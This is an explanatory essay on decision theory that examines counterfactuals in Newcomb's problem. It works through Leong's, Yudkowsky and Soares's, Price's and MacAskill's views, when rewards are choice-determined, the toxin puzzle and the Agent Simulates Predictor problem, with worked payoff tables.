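Leong's proposal is also incomplete. He says only that *f′* should have "certain as of yet unstated similarities to f", and many functions output two-boxing on this input. One might match *f* except for a special rule about Omega's boxes, another might follow CDT everywhere, a third might share all of *f*'s goals but make an arithmetic mistake, and a fourth might have no interest in money. Omega leaves the second box empty for all of them, so the $1,000 in the table doesn't depend on which one we pick. But they are very different minds, and Schwarz's example of the man at the cliff edge shows that it can matter which one we imagine.

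If we require *f′* to be too similar to *f*, there may be no alternative left. Suppose *f* always maximises utility and one-boxing is the best choice. Then no *f′* that also maximises utility can take both boxes. Leong distinguishes the question "What decision maximises utility?" from "What decision maximises utility for a utility maximiser?" The second question allows only one choice unless there is a tie. A counterfactual two-boxer must therefore lack the trait that explains why the real agent took one box.

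Problems also arise when *f′* is too unlike *f*. Leong describes a variant in which one-boxers then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while two-boxers choose between nothing and $10 million. If *f′* differs from *f* only in its treatment of the boxes, it will choose the $10 million. If *f′* doesn't take money into account, it may well choose nothing. The value of two-boxing therefore depends on which *f′* we chose. Leong's solution is to evaluate a policy that covers all three decisions at once. This gives a definite answer, but it no longer measures what the first choice was worth by itself.

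Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered and rejected a similar theory, which they call FDT′. Under FDT′, an agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They object that Omega predicts the output of the agent's actual function. To make the prediction match the imagined act, we would have to suppose that everyone who predicts the actual function predicts as if it behaved like the new one, which reintroduces the logically impossible supposition.

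This seems right if the new function replaces the old one after Omega's examination. In Leong's alternative, however, the agent had *f′* all along, so Omega found *f′*, and we don't have to say how *f* would have behaved. The objection has more force when something other than the agent's past links it to another process. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the possibility that two species on different planets independently arrive at the same decision procedure. Giving an agent on one planet a different past doesn't change its counterpart on the other. Leong would replace *f* there too, because he replaces it in every linked process. But then we must already know which processes are linked, so his method needs the same list of dependencies as FDT.

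### Does the past have to depend on the choice?

In the last three rows of the table, a different choice goes with a different prediction, although the prediction came first. One-boxers can't comfortably explain this by backwards causation, because, as *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) points out, Nozick explicitly excluded it from the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they need it. On their account, a follower of FDT can accept that no signal travels from the act back to the prediction. She just thinks it foolish to imagine the act changing without the output, or the output changing without the prediction.

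Leong replied to the objection in March 2021, in *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*. By then he had given up the earlier post's account of counterfactuals, which relied on erasing known facts, but he still favoured consistent counterfactuals. He begins with a student who reasons that the result of Friday's exam has been fixed since the beginning of time, so studying is pointless. The result is fixed, but partly because the student's decision is fixed. Only one course of events is real, and we construct the others to compare them. If a constructed alternative can have a different future, Leong sees no reason why it can't have a different past.

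When we construct a counterfactual, we start from the new choice and work backwards to a past that fits it. But within the counterfactual, causes still come before their effects. For example, a two-boxer's mind leads Omega to predict two-boxing and later leads the agent to take both boxes. So Leong finds "if I made a different choice, then the past would be different" misleading. He would rather say that a version of me who chooses differently belongs to a counterfactual with a different past.

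That answers anyone who pictures an influence travelling back in time, but it is less convincing against philosophers who define causation by comparing counterfactuals. On their definition, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The choice therefore does cause the prediction, if consistent counterfactuals are the right ones to compare. Leong replies that a difference in the past isn't enough to count as backwards causation. If someone insists on defining backwards causation that way, he would concede the point and ask why it matters.

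Neal thinks CDT can recommend one-boxing using only forward causation. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness (roughly, that a mind is what it does, whatever it is made of) the simulation would be conscious too. The agent then can't tell whether it is the real participant or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes Omega to put in the million. If the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares only about what the real participant gets, one-boxing gains an average of $500,000 through the simulation, while two-boxing gains an average of $500 through the real boxes. Neal allows that this may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, and he recommends two-boxing with realistic, less accurate predictors. The $1,001,000 in the table assumes that the agent knows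 it isn't a simulation.

Contrary to Leong, the philosopher Huw Price holds that one-boxing does count as a cause of the prediction. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 14*, quotes him as saying that "causes are just means to ends". Price wants the predictor to put the million in the box, and one-boxing gets him that, so it counts as a cause. This reflects his general account of causation, which, according to *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020), is that B is an effect of A if and only if doing A is a means of bringing about B from an agent's perspective. Edmonds, a two-boxer for many years, says his conversations with Price changed his mind, partly because he came to think quantum mechanics at least permits backwards causation.

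Price and Liu (2018) argue in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* that if declining the $1,000 causes Omega to have filled the box, then CDT agrees with EDT that one-boxing is rational. In Sjölander's recipe, the prediction would then be downstream of the act, and the first row of the table would also show $1,000.

In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) reject Price's position. They hold that in Newcomb's problem the contents of the box must be causally independent of the choice, because otherwise CDT and EDT wouldn't disagree about what to do. That shows only that Price would need another name for his version of the problem. A harder question for him is whether one-boxing really gets anyone the million. A two-boxer will say that the money was already there and that the one-boxer merely left $1,000 behind. To answer, Price has to say what would have been in the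 box if the one-boxer had taken both, which is the question the four constructions started from.

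## When a mental difference cannot affect the reward

Omega leaves the second box empty for every two-boxer, so we can work out what a two-boxer receives without knowing what else he thinks. The idea behind this shortcut came from a dispute about whether Newcomb's problem is fair.

Defenders of CDT have often complained that Newcomb's problem is unfair. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded that if somebody is good at predicting behaviour and pays people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the complaint in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). He can imagine a being who pays only people with a particular gene, whatever they choose. He can also imagine one who pays only people who choose an option because its English description comes last in alphabetical order. Good reasoning doesn't help with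 either being. But Omega pays the million to anyone it expects to take one box, whether that person follows EDT, alphabetical order or a hunch.

Yudkowsky applies this to a dialogue by James Joyce, in which Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Irene asks Rachel if she wishes she were the type to refuse. Rachel admits that she does, since a million dollars was waiting for those who refuse, but says she wishes for Irene's options without approving of her choice. Yudkowsky replies that the choice is the only thing about Irene worth envying, because her genes and way of thinking earned her nothing by themselves. Rachel would have been just as rich if she had been any other kind of person who refuses.

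### From the alphabet to a definition

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), a manuscript on a forerunner of FDT, turns the alphabetical chooser into a full problem. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. A superintelligence will kill the chooser's three-year-old daughter unless the chooser picks a box by the rule "take whichever comes first in the alphabet". Taking box A to save her doesn't count, because the superintelligence monitors the chooser's thoughts and wants the rule itself to produce the choice. A human parent probably couldn't meet this condition. A program that can rewrite its own code could save her by adding an exception that makes it choose alphabetically, without calculating consequences, for one hour on the right day.

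Two parents can both take box A here and end up with very different outcomes. Yudkowsky doesn't think the case counts against weighing consequences, because the superintelligence is simply prejudiced in favour of one method. To exclude such cases, he defines a *decision-determined* problem as one in which all agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff, regardless of the algorithm that produced it. He also calls these problems *algorithm-invariant*, and thinks nearly all the problems in the literature qualify. Anyone who draws up a payoff table with one row for each act takes this condition for granted, because the table has no separate rows for different kinds of reasoner.

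A payoff can depend on more than the decision even if everyone who has made the same decision *so far* has received the same payoff. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Nearly everyone takes vaccine A and is ill for a week, while the few who take vaccine B are all ill for a month. There are two genotypes, and by coincidence only people with the first have ever taken vaccine B. Someone with the second would have been ill for only a day. If people know their genotypes and these facts, it's sensible for those with the first to take vaccine A and foolish for those with the second, although both groups make the same choice and get the same result.

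So Yudkowsky requires that the rules generating the payoffs never refer to any property of the agent except how it chooses in a decision it actually faces at some point in the problem. Newcomb's problem uses this property twice, once when Omega decides whether to fill the second box and again when the agent takes one box or both. Yudkowsky points out that Nozick's original version breaks the condition, because someone who tosses a coin and ends up taking only the second box finds it empty.

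Yudkowsky and Soares later called a problem "fair", informally, if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They agree that a problem is unfair if it rewards or punishes an agent for its decision procedure, but they consider it fair to reward an agent based on a prediction of what it will do. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong suggests that consistent counterfactuals might cover about the same range of problems, though he would also count as fair some problems in which a program's running time affects its reward.

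"Fair" is an awkward name because it can lead to arguments about who deserves what. When imagining another choice, it is enough to know whether the reward is *choice-determined*, meaning that it depends on what the agent chooses or would choose and on nothing else about its mind.

### Grouping minds by what they choose

Take all the minds that could face a given problem, including ones that never will. Write *c*(*m*) for the choice that mind *m* makes and *r*(*m*) for the reward it receives. The reward is choice-determined if, for any two minds *m* and *n*:

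- whenever *c*(*m*) = *c*(*n*), *r*(*m*) = *r*(*n*).

We can group the minds by the choice they make. Everyone in a group receives the same reward, so we can rank the groups by reward without knowing how many members each group has or anything else about its members.

In the ten-dollar case, many different minds would choose B. One prefers the letter B, another misread the instructions, and a third is almost exactly like the agent who chose A. They all get $5, so that agent can ask what he would have gotten by choosing B without deciding which of these minds he would have had. Each differs from his own, but no detail of the difference beyond the choice itself can change the answer.

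If Omega sometimes errs, the condition is slightly different. The chance of each prediction must depend on the mind only through the choice. Two one-boxers may then receive different sums because Omega was right about one and wrong about the other, but this doesn't necessarily violate the condition. Yudkowsky allows for it by attaching a lottery to each choice instead of a fixed payoff. If Omega fills the second box with 90% probability for anyone who will take only that box, all one-boxers face the same lottery, and the problem is still decision-determined.

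Let *q*₁ be the probability that Omega predicts one-boxing when the agent will in fact one-box, and *q*₂ the probability that it predicts one-boxing when the agent will take both. The condition says that *q*₁ is the same for every one-boxer and *q*₂ is the same for every two-boxer. Then:

- A one-boxer can expect *q*₁ × $1,000,000.
- A two-boxer can expect $1,000 + *q*₂ × $1,000,000.

One-boxers do better on average if *q*₁ − *q*₂ is greater than 0.001. If Omega is right with probability *p* about everyone, then *q*₁ is *p* and *q*₂ is 1 − *p*, so one-boxers do better when *p* is above 0.5005. But an overall accuracy of 90% doesn't guarantee that they do better. Accuracy can also vary between people. Omega might be right 99% of the time about people who decide quickly and 81% of the time about people who decide slowly. If there are equally many of each, the overall accuracy is 90%, but a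 quick one-boxer can expect $990,000 and a slow one only $810,000.

Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria who reasons this way. Given the rules of a decision-determined problem, Gloria works out which lottery goes with each choice and makes the choice whose lottery she values most. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box. No other agent can systematically do better than Gloria on such problems, because an agent's reasons don't change the lottery that goes with its choice, and Gloria has already compared those lotteries.

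Randy, a follower of CDT, watches Gloria leave the $1,000 behind and asks whether she believes she would have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. He suspects she thinks her hand can affect what is in the box. Yudkowsky replies that she need not think this. Gloria could be a short computer program that reads the rules from a small file and looks up the best row. This answers the charge of superstition well, but it doesn't make Gloria's method right, and Yudkowsky doesn't yet claim that it is.

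### Charging for slow thought

Suppose some people facing a perfect Omega make up their minds in a second and others take an hour. Omega ignores how long they take, so quick and slow one-boxers both get $1,000,000, and quick and slow two-boxers both get $1,000. A quick one-boxer who wonders what she would get by taking both boxes can imagine either a quick or a slow two-boxer, and the answer is $1,000 either way.

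Now let Omega charge slow thinkers a fee *F*, whatever they choose. (The fee example and the error bound that follows from it are this reference's own, and don't come from Yudkowsky or Leong.)

| | Quick mind | Slow mind |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 − *F* |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 − *F* |

The reward is no longer choice-determined, because members of the same group can receive different amounts. But a $100 fee is too small to change which group is better off. The worst-paid one-boxer is a slow one, who receives $999,900, and the best-paid two-boxer is a quick one, who receives $1,000. In general, every one-boxer does better than every two-boxer as long as *F* is below $999,000, because $1,000,000 − *F* is then more than $1,000. Within that limit, we can still tell which group is better off without knowing how fast anybody thinks.

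Above $999,000, a slow one-boxer does worse than a quick two-boxer, and the comparison between the groups can depend on who is in them. Let *u* be the proportion of one-boxers who are slow and *v* the proportion of two-boxers who are slow. The average one-boxer gets $1,000,000 − *uF* and the average two-boxer gets $1,000 − *vF*, so one-boxers are ahead only if (*u* − *v*) × *F* is less than $999,000. With a fee of $1,500,000, the averages look like this:

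| One-boxers who are slow | Two-boxers who are slow | Average one-boxer | Average two-boxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $250,000 | −$749,000 |
| 90% | 10% | −$350,000 | −$149,000 |
| 100% | 0% | −$500,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers are well ahead in the first row and behind in the other two. In all three rows, the rules are the same, and a mind that takes one box gets $999,000 more than an equally fast mind that takes both. The ranking changes only because the proportion of slow minds in each group changes.

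The difficulty takes a different form for an individual. Suppose a slow one-boxer has just lost $500,000 and asks what would have happened if he had taken both boxes. He would have lost $1,499,000 as a slow two-boxer, but gained $1,000 as a quick one. He can't get an answer without saying which he means, and the rules of the problem don't specify which.

### How much difference can we ignore?

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Suppose every mind that chooses *a* receives a reward within *e* of some central value *A*, and every mind that chooses *b* receives a reward within *e* of some central value *B*, where *A* is the larger. The worst-off member of the first group gets at least *A* − *e*. The best-off member of the second gets at most *B* + *e*. So everyone in the first group does better than everyone in the second if *A* − *e* is more than *B* + *e*, that is, if:

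- *A* − *B* > 2*e*.

In the fee example, we can take the central values to be halfway between the quick and slow rewards. They are then $1,000,000 − *F*/2 and $1,000 − *F*/2, and *e* is *F*/2. The central values differ by $999,000, and 2*e* is *F*, so the limit is the same as before.

The bound also works for expected rewards, so it applies to the Omega that reads quick minds better than slow ones. One-boxers can expect $990,000 if they are quick and $810,000 if they are slow, which are both within $90,000 of $900,000. Two-boxers can expect $11,000 if they are quick and $191,000 if they are slow, which are both within $90,000 of $101,000. The central values differ by $799,000, far more than the required $180,000. Everyone who takes one box can therefore expect more than anyone who takes both, even though Omega's accuracy also depends on how quick their minds are.

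When the central values differ by less than 2*e*, the ranking may still be right, but it is no longer guaranteed, and we have to find out more about the minds involved. Even when the ranking is guaranteed, the difference between the central values may be off by as much as 2*e* as a measure of how much another choice would have cost. With a $100 fee, a quick one-boxer would have lost $999,000 by being a quick two-boxer and $999,100 by being a slow two-boxer. That $100 gap is too small to matter for most purposes.

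Outside thought experiments, few rewards depend on the choice alone, so some allowance of this kind seems necessary. Yudkowsky's example is a driver who will rescue a stranded traveller only if he expects the traveller to pay him afterwards. The driver judges by the traveller's face, and some people blush more readily than others whether or not they will pay. If blushing makes only a small difference to the chance of rescue, we can probably ignore it.

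### Adam presses the wrong button

The grouping argument requires a definite way to assign each mind a choice. This is usually trivial, because people do what they mean to do. The forum post *Involuntary one boxers* describes a hypothetical world where people choose by pressing one of two buttons, but everyone has occasional muscle spasms that can make them press the button they didn't intend. The predictor takes these spasms into account.

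A reader of the post replied with the story of Adam, who believes in one-boxing and can recite the arguments for it. A stroke has damaged his spatial awareness, so whenever he means to press the one-box button, he presses the two-box button without realizing it. He is surprised to be handed two boxes, one of them empty. The predictor was still correct, because it had to predict which button Adam would press, and he was always going to press the two-box button.

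If we group people by what they intend, Adam belongs with the one-boxers but gets $1,000 while the others get $1,000,000, so the reward isn't choice-determined. If we group them by which button they press, he belongs with the two-boxers and gets the same reward as the rest of them. We must therefore group people by whatever Omega is predicting. Convictions and declarations, however sincere, don't count unless they affect which button the person presses.

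The same reply describes Bob, a left-handed baby in a high chair. Bob has no views on decision theory, but he flails his left hand more vigorously than his right and reliably hits the one-box button first. The predictor foresees this and fills the box, so left-handed babies end up much richer than right-handed ones. Handedness affects the reward only by affecting which button the baby presses, which the condition allows. A left-handed baby seated so that he hit the two-box button would get $1,000 like anyone else, so the predictor is not rewarding left-handedness in the way that the being who rewards a gene does.

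Saying that Bob *chose* one box is odd, and saying that Adam chose two is almost as odd. Yudkowsky tries to avoid the difficulty by refusing to separate a decision from the act. He once knew a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station. The rabbi thought this was permissible as long as he intended to buy petrol when he turned in and then changed his mind. Yudkowsky says this kind of trick will not fool Omega. He defines an agent's type of decision by what it actually ends up doing and ignores temporary resolutions along the way. But he also says that if a brain seizure sometimes makes an agent do something other than what it decided, we should treat the seizure as a chance event that comes after the decision.

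These two remarks are consistent if everyone is equally prone to seizures. Suppose a spasm reverses one press in ten for everybody, and Omega correctly foresees the final press. A person who means to take one box expects 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000, or $900,100. A person who means to take both expects 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $100,900. Everyone with the same intention faces the same lottery, so one-boxing has the higher average payoff whether we group people by intention or by the button they press. For Adam the two remarks conflict, because his error is his own and happens every time. He is a two-boxer according to the first remark, but a one-boxer whose stroke costs him $999,000 according to the second.

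This matters when Adam asks what would have happened if he had chosen differently. If he means "if I had pressed the other button", he would have a million dollars. If he means "if I had intended the opposite", it depends on whether he would still have pressed the wrong button. If so, he could have become a millionaire by trying to take both boxes.

### May the prediction change with the choice?

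A follower of CDT can accept the grouping argument and still take both boxes. Rachel doesn't dispute that every refuser is richer than she is. She objects that refusers have full boxes in front of them and she has an empty one, so comparing the groups doesn't settle what she should do about her own box. With a perfect predictor, no mind in either group receives the $1,001,000 that CDT assigns to a one-boxer who had taken both. The condition determines what each kind of mind receives, but not whether we should compare a mind with another kind of mind or with the same mind acting differently.

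Critics of FDT rely on this gap. *On Functional Decision Theory* grants that in a version with transparent boxes, almost all one-boxers get a million dollars while most two-boxers get $1,000. It still maintains that two-boxing is rational, because two-boxing guarantees $1,000 more. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes a similar point with Joe, who takes a pill that visibly disposes him to ignore threats, whatever the cost. Tom sees this and stops threatening him. Later, a mental glitch makes Tom threaten Joe anyway, and Joe ignores the threat, with disastrous results. The disposition was good to have, but that doesn't show that acting on it was a good idea.

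Yudkowsky concedes that he hasn't proved CDT irrational. He claims that CDT agents who expect decision-determined problems will wish they were like Gloria. He also describes a narrower class of problems on which nobody can outperform CDT agents. In an *action-determined* problem, the rules may refer only to acts the agent has already performed. Newcomb's problem doesn't qualify, since Omega fills the box before the agent acts. Yudkowsky admits there is "a scent of justice" about holding people responsible only for what they have done. A defender of CDT could adopt this as the standard of fairness, and the grouping argument gives no reason to prefer the wider standard.

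The gap can also trouble followers of FDT. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts in the same way as a copy of Fiona, their model follower of FDT. Suppose the copy picks A. Everyone who picks A loses and everyone who picks B wins, whatever their reasons, so under the rules the reward is choice-determined and B is the better choice. But Fiona runs the same procedure as the copy, so she picks A and loses. If her procedure had produced B instead, the copy would have picked B too, and she would still have lost. Yudkowsky and Soares find the game intuitively unfair to her, but admit that they don't know how to define fairness precisely enough to exclude it. The grouping argument correctly implies that people who pick B win, but whether that helps Fiona depends on whether the copy's choice should change when she imagines changing her own.

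## Rewards that depend on more than the choice

In the game that punishes Fiona's copy, everyone who picks B receives the same reward. In other problems, two agents can make the same choice and receive different rewards because one of them thought for longer, intended something else or has a different gene. Sometimes we can solve this by redefining "the choice" to include more than the final act, but whether that works depends on what we have to add.

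### Long and short programs

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* describes programs that output either A or B, and that take either a short or a long time to do so. The reward depends only on these two facts. Suppose these are the rewards:

| | Short running time | Long running time |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs A | $10 | $4 |
| Outputs B | $5 | $12 |

If a program quickly outputs A, it would have received either $5 or $12 for B, depending on how fast we imagine it running. It helps to treat speed as part of the option. There are then four options, such as "B, slowly", instead of two, and all programs that take the same option receive the same reward.

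Leong thinks the problem is fair, to a first approximation, because one program could win whatever the rewards were. It would work out the four rewards, find the largest, and then answer either at once or after running for a long time. With these rewards, it would run for a long time and then output B.

This works only if the program can finish its calculation and still count as short, because it can then waste time if a slower option has a higher reward. Suppose the reward for a quick A rises to $20, and comparing the four rewards takes longer than a short program is allowed. Any program that makes the comparison can then get at most $12, while one that outputs A without comparing gets $20. With the original rewards, the slow comparison wouldn't have lowered the program's reward, because the best option was a slow one.

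Leong also points out that an AI usually has to deal with more than one problem. Code for handling other situations takes time to run, as does any checking of calculations or philosophical assumptions. He therefore treats fairness as a matter of degree, depending on how much extra processing a program can do before it must settle for a short answer.

His test is whether somebody could write a program that wins. We may instead want to know what an existing slow program would have received for choosing B quickly. The answer is $5, but only a faster program could have collected it.

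### Choices still to come

The reward may also depend on what the agent chooses later, as in Leong's variant where one-boxers are then offered $1,000 or $2,000 and two-boxers nothing or $10 million. If the predictor is perfect, the totals are:

| | Then takes the smaller sum | Then takes the larger sum |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $10,001,000 |

Which first choice is better depends on how many people later take the larger sum. Let *u* be the proportion of one-boxers who take it, and *v* the proportion of two-boxers who do. The average one-boxer gets $1,001,000 + *u* × $1,000, and the average two-boxer gets $1,000 + *v* × $10,000,000. Two-boxers get more on average if *v* is greater than 0.1 + 0.0001*u*, which requires only slightly more than a tenth of them to accept the $10 million.

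Leong's method can't guarantee that the agent will take the larger sum in the later offer. If we insist that the imagined agent maximises utility, it has only one possible first choice, and otherwise we don't know what it will do with that offer. Most people would assume that it takes the larger sum, and would compare $1,002,000 with $10,001,000.

This is why Leong evaluates policies that cover all three decisions. The eight policies produce only four different total rewards, because a one-boxer's plans for the $10 million never affect its reward. The best policies take both boxes and then the $10 million. Evaluating a policy doesn't require knowing whether the agent maximises utility, because the policy already specifies the later choice.

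This redescription seems natural, since we are adding another choice to the first one. But it requires an agent that will follow the whole policy. For example, someone who takes both boxes and then refuses the $10 million on principle leaves with $1,000.

### Paid to intend

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an offer from an eccentric billionaire. He has a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. If a reliable brain scanner detects that intention, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you are free to change your mind after that.

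The million is harder to win than it seems. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you expect to leave the vial alone for that reason, you don't now intend to drink it. You could plan to form the intention and abandon it after midnight, but someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink it either.

The contract forbids giving yourself another reason to drink, for example by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, you have no evidence that people get the million only when they drink, because in Kavka's story either you are the first person to receive the offer or past winners drank less often than past losers.

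People who leave the vial alone have a million dollars if they intended at midnight to drink it, and nothing otherwise. Unlike the predictor who faced Adam after his stroke, the billionaire pays people based on what they intend to do, regardless of whether they will do it.

A policy that covers only acts doesn't help. Two people can both be disposed to leave the vial alone in the afternoon, although only one of them sincerely intended to drink it the night before. We could instead count the intention as the choice, and then the reward depends on nothing else. But Kavka argues that you can't form an intention just because it pays, any more than you can believe something because someone pays you to. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the act, such as something good about it or its consequences. The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin,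 but you have no reason to drink it.

If Kavka is right, the redescribed problem has a clear best option that a clear-headed agent can't choose. Someone who does intend to drink must differ from that agent in more than this intention. He may wrongly believe that he has to drink to get the money, or he may be one of what Kavka calls the "strange people" who never release themselves from a promise to themselves. "You would have been a millionaire if you had intended to drink it" is true of such people but poor advice for anyone else. Wapner (2024) reaches a similar impasse in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, where he builds a mathematical model to find the best course of action and concludes that a rational player can't use the model, because the action it identifies as best is irrational.

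### Predictors that read a trait

Omega could also look at something less direct than the chooser's mind. *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* describes an Omega that looks only at people's DNA. It puts the million in the second box if they lack a "two-boxing gene" and leaves the box empty if they have the gene. *Did EDT get it right all along?* credits the problem to Caspar Oesterheld.

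Suppose half of all people have the gene, 90% of those with it take both boxes, and 90% of those without it take only one. Then 90% of one-boxers find a million dollars, so one-boxers average $900,000, while two-boxers average $101,000. An ordinary predictor with 90% accuracy produces the same averages, but there everyone who takes one box may have the same 90% chance of finding the million. In the gene case, one-boxers are certain to find the million if they lack the gene and certain to find nothing if they have it.

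We can't treat the gene as part of the choice, because nobody chooses their genes. We could treat it as part of the agent's circumstances and compare people with the gene only to each other, and likewise people without it. Without the gene, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000. With the gene, taking one box yields nothing and taking both yields $1,000. The reward is now choice-determined within each group, and two-boxing earns more in both. But an agent who doesn't know whether it has the gene could object that its choice is good evidence about which group it is in.

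*Did EDT get it right all along?* suggests asking how the trait influences people. If it changes what they want, they may notice the desire before acting, in which case the act tells them nothing more about the trait. If they can't notice any such effect, the post argues that they should use the evidence the act provides. If the gene changes how people reason about decisions, an Omega that reads the gene would be reading part of what determines the output of their decision procedure, much as the original Omega does.

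To apply FDT, an agent needs to know which of these situations it is in. FDT counts a prediction as changing with the choice only if both depend on the output of the agent's procedure. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that most predictions wouldn't meet this condition. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and English people both, and the predictor might know only where you come from. Or the predictor might have painted the transparent box your favourite colour, knowing you will struggle to leave it behind. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes, although its supporters were drawn to it largely because it recommends taking one.

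MacAskill then describes a series of cases. In the first, a physical process *S* inclines people to take one box, and also directly causes the money to be in the second box. FDT recommends taking both. In the next, an observer examines *S*, works out that you will take one box, and therefore puts the money there. FDT presumably recommends one box. MacAskill asks why it should matter that the influence of *S* passes through an observer. The observers could understand less and less of what they are doing, or *S* itself could gradually become more complicated until it resembles a predictor. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

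A follower of FDT can reply that the advice can change suddenly even when the values of the options change gradually. Let *w* be the agent's probability that the prediction depends on its procedure, and suppose the prediction is accurate if it does. One-boxing is then better by $999,000 if the prediction depends on the procedure, and worse by $1,000 if it doesn't. Its expected advantage is *w* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so the advice changes when *w* is 0.001. At that point the two options are worth the same, so a small mistake about *w* costs little. CDT's advice changes in a similar way if the agent is unsure whether Omega fills the box before the choice or after watching it.

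This reply assumes there is a fact for the agent to be uncertain about, which MacAskill denies. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever ours would display none, and vice versa. If its users read the minus sign as we do, it calculates a sum and then negates it. If they use the sign to mean "positive", it runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation. Nothing inside the calculator determines which description is right. MacAskill thinks the same is true of a predictor and the agent it predicts, so FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation. This seems to me the more serious objection, because no probability *w* can represent uncertainty about a fact that doesn't exist.

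Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing when the predictor knows only something like nationality. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor did its work. By contrast, Pollock (2009), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, thinks the usual arguments on both sides are incomplete until we consider how the predictor makes its prediction, and that doing so supports a form of CDT.

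In a comment on the critique, Demski adds that FDT was partly vague by design, as an umbrella term for a family of theories. He prefers to defend updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses the policy with the highest expected value under the probabilities the agent had before observing anything. But he grants that this leaves out uncertainty about logical facts, which is where the question of shared algorithms arises. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post from July 2026, sketches a "pragmatic" version of FDT meant to avoid possible problems with the theory's definitions.

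### When the agent can compute the prediction

More computing power can apparently make an agent worse off. In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, usually credited to Gary Drescher, the predictor can't run the agent's program in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much the agent can compute. But the agent can run the predictor's entire program and find out what the predictor predicted.

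Suppose an agent that follows UDT has computed the prediction. It then regards the contents of the second box as settled, so it reasons that taking both boxes will get it $1,000 more. The predictor can foresee this reasoning without simulating the agent, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent correctly computes that the box is empty, takes both and gets $1,000. A simpler agent that the predictor could expect to take one box would have received $1 million.

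*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a mathematical model of this, which it attributes to Vladimir Slepnev. Omega and the agent each search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the stronger axioms of set theory, but only searches proofs up to a certain length. Omega fills the box if it proves that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts brings $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof.

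If the agent has ZFC, it can prove that its taking one box is equivalent to Omega proving that it does. It therefore proves that one-boxing brings $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes one box.

If Omega has ZFC instead, the agent has enough computing power to check Omega's entire search, and it takes both boxes whether or not the box is full. When the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing brings $1,001,000. When it is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing brings $1,000 and finds nothing better. Omega can prove all this, so it leaves the box empty. A reader of the post suggests that two-boxing might be right here, because the agent's axioms don't guarantee that Omega's are consistent. But the reader still worries that the agent can prove that one-boxing would bring nothing but can't prove that it would bring a million.

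Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?* (2019) questions whether the problem is fair. The predictor is reliable only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, so two agents that both take one box may receive different amounts. In the mathematical model, when Omega's search has a length limit, a program that always takes one box gets the million. Another program that also takes one box gets nothing if it reasons so much before choosing that Omega finds no proof within the limit.

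One reader replied that the problem captures something about real bargaining and doesn't seem impossible to solve, so there is little point in defining a class of fair problems that excludes it. If one theory does well on such problems and another does well elsewhere, an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faces and then use the appropriate theory. But the predictor must also foresee the outcome of this extra step. An agent might succeed by taking one box before it runs the simulation, for reasons simple enough for the predictor to follow, but might fail if it first spends a long time classifying the problem.

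Another reader had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, and agreed with Leong that Agent Simulates Predictor fits none of them. But none of the three covers ordinary computer programs either, so this doesn't settle whether the problem is fair. A third reader imagined a long series of these problems, with a predictor that learns from earlier rounds. If the agent consistently follows a policy, the predictor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's source code. The problem then looks fair, because only the policy matters. This is a good argument about predictors that learn, but it doesn't help an agent who faces a predictor with a fixed limit.

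### What may count as a choice

Defining the choice more broadly deals fully with rewards that depend on later choices. It also deals fully with rewards that depend on running time, as long as comparing the options doesn't take the agent too long. It doesn't deal with rewards that depend on genes or nationality. In the toxin puzzle, it produces an option that a rational agent can't select at will. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it helps only partly, because the agent can decide to stop computing but has no control over how much the predictor can understand.

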